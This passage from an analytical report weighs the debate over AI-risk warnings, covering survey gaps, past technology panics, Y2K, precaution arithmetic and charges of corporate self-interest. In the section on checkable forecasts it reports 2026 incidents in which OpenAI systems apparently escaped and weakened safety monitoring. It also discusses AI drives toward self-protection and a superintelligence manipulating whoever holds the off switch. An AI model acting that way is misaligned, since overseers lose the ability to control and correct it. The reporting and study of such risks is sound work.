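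### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

US adults and staff at Anthropic had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked both groups mostly the same questions. Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees took part in August 2026. The agreement about current AI suggests that outdated impressions are not common among Americans, since people who held them would probably rate today's AI much lower than the people who build it do.

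| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of employed adults' time | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

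In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers therefore doubt that staff and the public have different views of how the labour market works. They think the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, and the answers about time saved at work fit that explanation.

Other differences probably matter too. Much of the work at an AI company is programming, which AI does especially well, whereas US workers include nurses and bus drivers. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. A comparison with programmers at ordinary firms would help separate the effect of working at Anthropic from the effect of being a programmer.

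The survey may also make the public look more decided than it is. Between 12 and 21 percent of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the percentages exclude them. Counting them lowers the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent of all adults. The adults were also volunteers from an online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet, and those people are probably the most likely to have an outdated picture of AI. An average can also hide a small group who think AI is useless. The results are therefore evidence against outdated impressions as a general explanation for public doubt, but the loop could still operate among committed opponents.

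Even the public takes AI's potential seriously. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, roughly double its usual rate. The median for staff was 17.1 percent. In late September the pollster put the same questions to 7,613 adults. The implied growth rate had hardly changed, at 5.6 percent, but the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. A five-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large, so at least some Americans were apparently still changing their minds about what AI will be able to do.

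## The charge of false alarm

People who warn of an AI catastrophe are often accused of crying wolf. Yampolskiy's list of critics' labels includes "technopanic", "alarmism" and "Frankenstein complex". Some critics argue that every new technology causes panic. At a conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought trains and electricity were "the end of the world". Others argue that earlier warnings about AI have already proved wrong. At the same event, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose's argument depends on what the people who warn about AI actually predicted.

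### Earlier technology panics

In the 18th century, people worried about addiction to novels. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) shows how closely fears like Preston's resemble later ones about television, video games and social media.

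Orben names the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push the same boulder uphill forever. It begins when people connect a new technology with something that already troubles them, such as youth crime. Politicians take up the worry, which lets them defend children against an industry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory, so they repeat the questions earlier researchers asked about the previous technology. Before they can give useful advice, attention moves to a newer technology. In the 1950s, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency and helped bring about restrictions on them. Teenage aggression continued, and people later blamed YouTube and video games.

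This history is a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence of danger. But it doesn't show that the alarms were false, because in Orben's account research never settled whether the old fears were justified, and people moved on to the next technology. Orben doesn't recommend ignoring such fears either. The University of Cambridge reports that she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University later argued in *Science* that evidence about the harms of digital technology, including AI, arrives too slowly, and that companies use the lack of evidence to resist regulation.

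Orben's examples also concern children and media, not catastrophe. The ones that people usually raise against AI warnings are more varied.

| Technology | What people feared | Who was worried | What experts thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Nerve damage and madness | Doctors, newspapers, passengers | Divided over the cause of the symptoms |
| Electricity | Death from overhead wires | City residents, some inventors | Wires could kill, but inventors disputed which current was safer |
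| Y2K | Computer failures, power cuts, recession | Programmers, politicians, consultants | The fault was real, but its effects were uncertain |
| Large Hadron Collider | A black hole that would swallow the Earth | A few people outside the field | No danger |

By 1864, accidents on British railways were killing 36 people and injuring 700 a year, according to Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine*. Other passengers seemed unhurt but developed tremors, paralysis or nightmares days later. The surgeon John Eric Erichsen blamed invisible damage to the spinal cord, while Herbert Page, a railway company's surgeon, thought fear alone could produce the symptoms. Two autopsies published in 1895 found no damage to the spinal cord. Erichsen was probably wrong about the cause, but many of the passengers were ill. Doctors also worried about ordinary journeys. Scientific American's *Wear of the System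 by Railway Traveling* describes a physician who rode in all three classes of carriage, and on the engine, to measure the effects on his breathing and pulse.

The fear of electricity was similar. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in the wires above a New York street, and residents demanded that companies bury their cables. It is hard to find anyone credible who thought that trains or electricity would end the world.

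Some people expected the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to destroy the Earth, and opponents sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop it. Physicists had strong evidence that it wouldn't, since cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

Nobody has an answer like that for AI, and leading researchers were among the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Expert opinion seems to have been calmer once. Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which was sceptical about both runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control. But expert reassurance is only as good as the reasons behind it, and the panel was judging machines that nobody had built, without anything like the billions of years of evidence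 that the physicists could point to.

Guo's examples therefore don't support her claim, although they show that doctors and engineers can misjudge a new danger. Lists of this kind also can't show how often alarms are false, because they leave out the warnings that proved right. In the 1920s, for example, doctors correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison people.

### Y2K and successful prevention

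Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. Programmers agreed that this fault, known as Y2K, existed, but disagreed about how much damage it would do. Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038* includes 1998 news clips in which a Senate panel said power failures could hit up to 40 percent of the United States, and the economist Ed Yardeni put the risk of a global recession at 40 percent. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) admitted that it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist.

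Some Y2K forecasts became calmer as 1 January 2000 approached. President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. Three weeks before the date, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) gave reasons not to panic, based on an examination of Cambridge University's computer systems.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards and trouble with a spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption. The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion preparing. Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion.

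This spending is hard to judge because New Year's Day would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the lack of trouble showed the repairs had worked. In News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten*, Harris Miller, the head of an industry association, compared the critics to people who tell a surgeon that an operation was no big deal because the patient is fine.

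Miller's medical comparison assumes that the Y2K bug would have done serious harm if left alone. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) pointed out that Italy had done much less to prepare than the United States, and Eastern Europe almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. He also argued that there were no warning signs before 2000. Gartner, a consultancy, had expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, as organisations began to use dates in the following year, which implied about twice as many failures in later years. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. He concluded that most of the money was wasted, and that for most systems it would have been cheaper to repair faults as they appeared.

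The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replied that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Senate committee added that countries which started late had learned from others' repairs, and that some organisations had set their clocks back. These replies weaken Quiggin's comparison, but they don't justify all of the forecasts. In early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips embedded in machinery to fail. By the end of the year, testing had reduced the forecast to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The forecast fell because experts had better information, so the earlier estimate was too high.

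Some of the Y2K spending was probably necessary and some excessive, but nobody knows the proportions. Quiggin later noted in *Y2K* that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or whether the response was worth its cost. Even so, 63 percent of the 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in a survey he cites said Y2K had been mostly hype.

Unlike Y2K, AI risk has no fixed date or known repair. If one country lost control of a very powerful system, every other country would also be affected, so nobody could repeat Quiggin's comparison for an AI catastrophe. As a result, neither the people who warn about AI nor their critics can show whether precautions have prevented a catastrophe since 2023 or one was never possible.

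### Predictions and precautions

Critics of AI warnings often cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 the company announced the model but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. News outlets reported that OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but the company said it was not sure it was right to hold the model back. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

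OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months to look for harms much smaller than a catastrophe. It had not predicted a catastrophe, so the case can't count as a failed prediction of one. The delay may have been unnecessary, but it had few downsides, and people do now use more capable models for scams.

Early proposals to regulate AI by computing power are a better example for the critics. Regulators can measure how many calculations a company uses to train a model, which roughly indicates how capable the model will be. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have faced outside audits and had to pause or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above the lower limit, and no disaster followed. SB 1047,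 the Californian bill vetoed in 2024, set its main limit at 10²⁶, a thousand times The Future Society's lower limit.

A proposal to regulate a model is not a prediction that the model will cause a disaster, just as a speed limit is not a prediction that every fast driver will crash. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement of 2023 gave a date for a catastrophe. But a precaution can still be a mistake. Strict rules make sense only if the danger is large enough, so anyone who proposes them is making at least a rough claim about its size. In hindsight, a threshold of 10²³ was too low for rules that strict, and people who remember the proposal have reason to examine the next one more carefully.

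In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings with the example of a patient who insists on taking an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that nobody knew which dose would kill. Alexander thinks the same reasoning applies to limits on computing power.

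The comparison is fair to the people who proposed the limits, but it only holds if the danger keeps growing. Every drug is poisonous at some dose. Most people would agree that a sufficiently capable AI could do serious harm, for example by hacking important systems, but risk sceptics dispute whether more capability eventually brings a danger of extinction.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

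A simple rule for deciding whether to act on a warning is to take a precaution when

probability of the disaster × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution

Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cost 100, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs 2. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 2, so the precaution is worth taking.

Now suppose that people receive 20 separate warnings of this kind. Without precautions, an average of one disaster would happen, so 19 of the warnings will seem wrong. Acting on all of them costs 40, while ignoring all of them costs 100 on average. There is also a 36 percent chance (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times) that none of the disasters would have happened even without precautions. Every warning will then seem wrong, although acting on each one was the right decision at the time.

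The result depends on the numbers. If the precaution works only 30 percent of the time, it prevents an expected loss of 1.5 and isn't worth a cost of 2. If the true probability is 1 percent, even a perfect precaution isn't worth that cost. People who disagree about AI regulation can accept the same rule and often disagree about these numbers. A halt to AI development would also have a far higher cost than a safety test, since it would delay new medicines and other benefits, so justifying it takes a higher probability or a larger loss. If someone treats the loss from extinction as almost infinite, the rule justifies nearly any precaution against nearly any imaginable danger, which is a good reason to insist on some evidence for the probability.

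People who warn of an AI catastrophe should expect to look wrong most of the time. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33 percent. By that estimate, humanity will probably avoid one, and he expects to be teased then for having worried.

### False alarms in weather warnings

Even a justified warning may do harm if it seems to fail and people then ignore later warnings. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in weather forecasting, where about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

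The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher. This suggests that false alarms make people less likely to take shelter, although they did not observe what individuals did.

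Other research has found little or no effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Residents' own estimates of that share were also unrelated to the real figure, and people can hardly lose trust over false alarms they don't notice or remember. In 1996, authorities told people in South Carolina to evacuate for two hurricanes, both of which came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

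The conflict may be partly due to method, since Simmons and Sutter counted casualties while the other two teams asked people about their decisions. An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn observed decisions directly, though the stakes were invented. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice made people more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

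Warnings about AI may work differently from these. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, but a warning of extinction has no clear expiry date, so people may decide for themselves when it has failed, perhaps after a few months. Most people also know that tornadoes exist, whereas they may doubt that AI could cause extinction. The salting experiment suggests that stating a probability would help. Someone told there is "a 5 percent chance" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens than someone told only that AI could kill everyone.

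### What survival so far can show

Each new AI system that causes no catastrophe is some evidence against the people who warned about it, but how much depends on what they said. Alexander illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each new Western weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking a nuclear strike or that it has no chance. After three deliveries without a strike, the probability they give the first theory should fall only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

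The table extends his calculation to other probabilities. In every row, a person initially considers the warning and the view that there is no danger equally likely to be right.

| Chance of disaster claimed each time | Belief in the warning after 3 quiet outcomes | After 20 quiet outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 40% |
| 5% | 46% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |

Someone who said that GPT-4 would probably kill everyone should have lost nearly all credibility by now, while someone who gave each new generation a 2 percent chance of doing so has lost very little. A long run of releases without a catastrophe counts against even modest warnings, as the last column shows. It counts for less against warnings about systems much more capable than those released so far, which include most extinction warnings.

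Extinction also differs from other disasters because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the danger was small or people were lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change estimates of the risk, but humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety than an airline's years without a crash. The record of smaller AI accidents doesn't have this problem, because people survive to count them.

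None of this excuses a warning that nothing could disprove. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares's co-author, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects catastrophe. He may be right that nobody can know the date, but someone with a mistaken theory could say the same thing every year and never find out they were wrong. Alexander also accepts that if someone predicts before every election that one party will abolish democracy, and it never happens, listeners should eventually stop believing them, because nothing makes the danger rise with each election.

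### Forecasts that people can check sooner

Some forecasts can be proved wrong long before anyone knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so that forecast can't fail completely until 2043. His earlier forecast about radiologists did badly. In 2016 he said people should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them ten years later. Warnings that AI-generated fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections also look exaggerated, since researchers found no clear evidence that fakes changed the result of the American election.

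Forecasts about what AI would be able to do have often held up better. Before GPT-5 existed, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that people could already predict that AI would get much better within a few years. AI has since solved longstanding mathematical problems, which proved him right. These solutions also count against a sceptical objection on Yampolskiy's list, that AI can't come up with new plans. Carlsmith's main point was that if people can foresee that a more capable system will frighten them, they should already be worried, instead of waiting until they encounter it.

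Predictions about how AI would behave bear more directly on catastrophe. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. A common reply, also on Yampolskiy's list, was that such drives would appear only if someone programmed them in. The incidents of 2026 support Omohundro's argument to some extent. Nobody had told OpenAI's systems to escape in the Hugging Face incident or to weaken the company's safety monitoring. But no one has shown that these systems were trying to preserve themselves, and the known damage was limited. The incidents support the claim that capable AI can get around human control, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could permanently stop people from regaining control.

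The most useful forecasts for the next few years are about how this behaviour changes as AI improves. If people who fear a loss of control are right, more capable models should evade oversight more often or more skilfully, unless developers find better ways to prevent it. If newer models broke fewer rules despite having more freedom to act, and independent testers could rule out that they were just hiding violations better, that would be a good reason to worry less.

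## The charges of self-interest and conspiracy

Many critics dismiss AI warnings because they distrust the people who make them. They accuse AI companies of using fear to advertise their products, keep out competitors or draw attention away from harm they already do. Some also see a rich, quasi-religious movement behind the warnings. Each accusation rests on some real facts, but people with selfish motives can still be right.

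### What a motive can prove

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance of some danger and then hears one of these warnings. All the numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
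|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains somewhat from warning | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Company that would warn whatever the facts | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Employee who gives up a well-paid job to warn | 5% | 1% | 36% |

In the second row, the warning is no evidence either way, so the listener should stay at 10 percent. The company's motive is no reason to go lower. It is a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because its makers profit from fear, unless those makers are more likely to raise the alarm when AI is safe than when it is dangerous.

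Motives matter less when outsiders can check a claim. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. The announcement may have been good publicity for Anthropic, but outsiders could judge for themselves how dangerous the attack was.

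People who dismiss the danger can have a stake too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they would benefit if readers stopped worrying. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they answer critics who say their work will destroy the world, and object that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to. Their stake doesn't affect whether that objection is sound.

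### Danger as advertising

A product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Soon after the extinction statement of 2023, the science magazine Undark argued that "doomsaying is great marketing", because it would make businesses fear being left behind and governments fear losing to China. In *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, the columnist Parmy Olson called the extinction warnings partly a marketing tool and partly an effort to avoid scrutiny. Her *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026) argued that by April 2026 company heads had moved on from extinction to newer dangers, but that fear was still "the ultimate sales pitch".

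That spring, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. Brian Phillips of *The Ringer*, quoted by the media watchdog FAIR (Naureckas, 2026), replied that the industry had used this tactic before. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that a company that truly expects its products to cause enormous harm must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If it doesn't expect this, he says, it is "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few stockholders. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and compares it to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames but that it can't help this while less cautious carmakers exist.

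Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He says a careful company can lower the risk by developing safeguards that rivals copy, partly because they compete for the same staff and customers. He thinks a pause would be infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

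Amodei's answer logically refutes the dilemma, because a person can sincerely believe all of it. But the belief is also very convenient for the head of an AI company, since it makes caution a reason to win the race. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of essays by technology executives, presses this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He notes that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary of the essay, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale.

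The best evidence for the marketing charge would be internal documents planning warnings as publicity. None of these critics has produced any, so they rely on timing and on the contrast between what the companies say and what they do. Timing can be ambiguous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published his estimate of extinction risk, weeks before the expected share sale, many people took it for either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, two readings that can't easily both be right.

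The charge also doesn't easily explain why other AI companies didn't do the same. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have not advertised their models as threats to humanity, and Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, has often ridiculed people who do. If fear reliably sold AI, these companies should be using it too. Fear may help sell AI only for companies that want a reputation for caution, but that would be a weaker form of the charge.

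AI companies did not invent the worry about AI risk. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a post by someone who has been closely involved with the subject since at least 2009, points out that none of today's prominent AI companies existed then. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" for the same reason. He allowed that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mainly frightened of what they were about to build and wanted someone to defuse the race.

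Some people gave up a stake in the AI industry to warn about the technology. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Fortune (2026) compares his departure with those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024, and of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon from Anthropic in 2026. It argues that the earlier departures attracted less public response because there was no backlash against AI at the time. Leaving a company doesn't remove every interest, since Leike then joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a rival company. A company with thousands of employees will also lose a few who hold almost any opinion, so a single departure is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The marketing charge is harder to apply to Hinton, because he left the industry altogether.

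Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of reporting on companies and judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking. This is one journalist's impression, though a reasonable one. The warnings have also done little for the companies' popularity, since few Americans trust the people who run them. But if the warnings are advertising, they would be aimed at investors and business customers, who may have reacted differently.

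### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting startups. The Decoder links the attack to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. Clark called the accusation "perplexing". The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, and Amodei rebutted the charge himself (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

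The dispute grew as Anthropic asked for stricter regulation. In June 2026 the company proposed letting the government block powerful models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this would revive the accusations of regulatory capture and marketing.

Fortune (2026) reports that in August the investor Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand remark on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. People he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated his charge. Amodei replied on X that the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely was a false one. He pointed out that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit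 on corporate power, though he did not fully share their view.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next. Sacks again called this regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but he argued that these would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies may just want to block new competitors.

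The economics behind this are sound. If audits cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the largest companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a certification process would require.

But a law can exempt small companies. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it leaves most startups alone. Amodei's outline is also for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems. If the final law covered only those, Sacks's objection about small custom models would mostly fail. The exemption has a drawback, since safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. And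 a new company that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would still have to pay the costs of compliance. Reading a proposal's thresholds is therefore a better way to judge whether it amounts to capture than guessing at its author's motives.

In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted product liability (the right of injured people to sue) rather than government approval to discipline AI companies. Amodei replies that only a law can bind every company. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Liability could work well for ordinary harms, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

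Both sides spend heavily. Gizmodo compared Anthropic's $910,000 of lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million for super PACs that favour the industry. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, describes Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI moving into political spending. In the midterms, Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded rival super PACs. OpenAI's position has also varied with the rules proposed. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, but Undark notes that he also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too burdensome. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raises the question of whether Sacks was being hypocritical too, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles.

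People can distrust the companies and still want strict rules. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that "regulation should never come from industry", because a referee can't belong to one of the teams. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want the industry to police itself. He objects to Amodei comparing outside evaluators to banking regulators, whose inspections have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Leahy and Karpf treat the companies' self-interest as a reason to let someone else write the rules, not as a reason to think that AI is safe.

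### Extinction as a distraction

In April 2026, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, compared AI companies with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). He recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by moving attention from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, to a possible catastrophe that only they can claim to prevent.

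Kayser-Bril's main evidence is from 2023. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them stopped work. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

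Musk's behaviour fits the accusation well, since he set up his own AI company in the same month as the pause letter. The other evidence for it is weaker. A nonprofit organised the letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing. Kayser-Bril shows that von der Leyen talked about extinction before she tried to weaken the Act, but not that she tried to weaken it because of that talk. Industry lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States could explain her change of course just as well.

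Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take the distraction charge apart premise by premise. Most of them are philosophers, but Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper has an interest of its own. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future AI.
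2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry |
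| Executives dominate the debate | They already had money and power, and many academics signed the extinction statement too |
| Companies steer discussion to the future | They also respond to present scandals, as Google did when it withdrew a faulty image generator |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk |

The second premise is true only if attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and AI ethics organisations kept their funding, after warnings of extinction spread that spring. That August, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction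 makes people care less about present harms.

Some of these replies have become less convincing. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently framed the debate around future risks, but by late 2026 Amodei and Altman were both publishing proposals about systems far beyond human ability. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some distraction is possible, since cleaning biased training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but do nothing to prevent a takeover. They make a good case against the broad version of the charge, but not against every narrower one.

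The paper also examines two arguments that don't concern anyone's motives. The first is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so society can work on those failings and mostly ignore takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter. They add that if every technological harm counts as a human failing, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

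According to the second, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine, starting with the decision not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people could decide not to build it, but think a superintelligent system could get around the later chances, for example by manipulating whoever controls the off switch. A risk sceptic who doubts that any machine will be that capable is disagreeing about the danger itself, and neither side can settle that disagreement by examining the other's finances.

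### A wealthy movement

The broadest accusation is that a network of rich believers is behind the concern about AI risk. Academic writing often uses the name TESCREAL for it, an acronym that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made from seven overlapping movements. These movements include transhumanism, which hopes to improve humans through technology; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that AI's boosters and doomers share an outlook. According to Scroll.in's summary, both show a "religious-like faith" in technology that lets companies keep control of it.

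Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure. Few considered the power of large technology companies or the physical infrastructure that AI needs. This is a fair criticism of those papers. But Bareis and colleagues searched in September 2024 and left out blogs, books and other work without peer review, which they say dominates the debate. Their results therefore can't show that the best arguments for the danger are equally weak.

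Wealthy donors have funded work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and led an early investment in Anthropic. These links are a good reason to ask who paid for a report or a poll. They may also have brought the risk of extinction more attention than it would otherwise have received.

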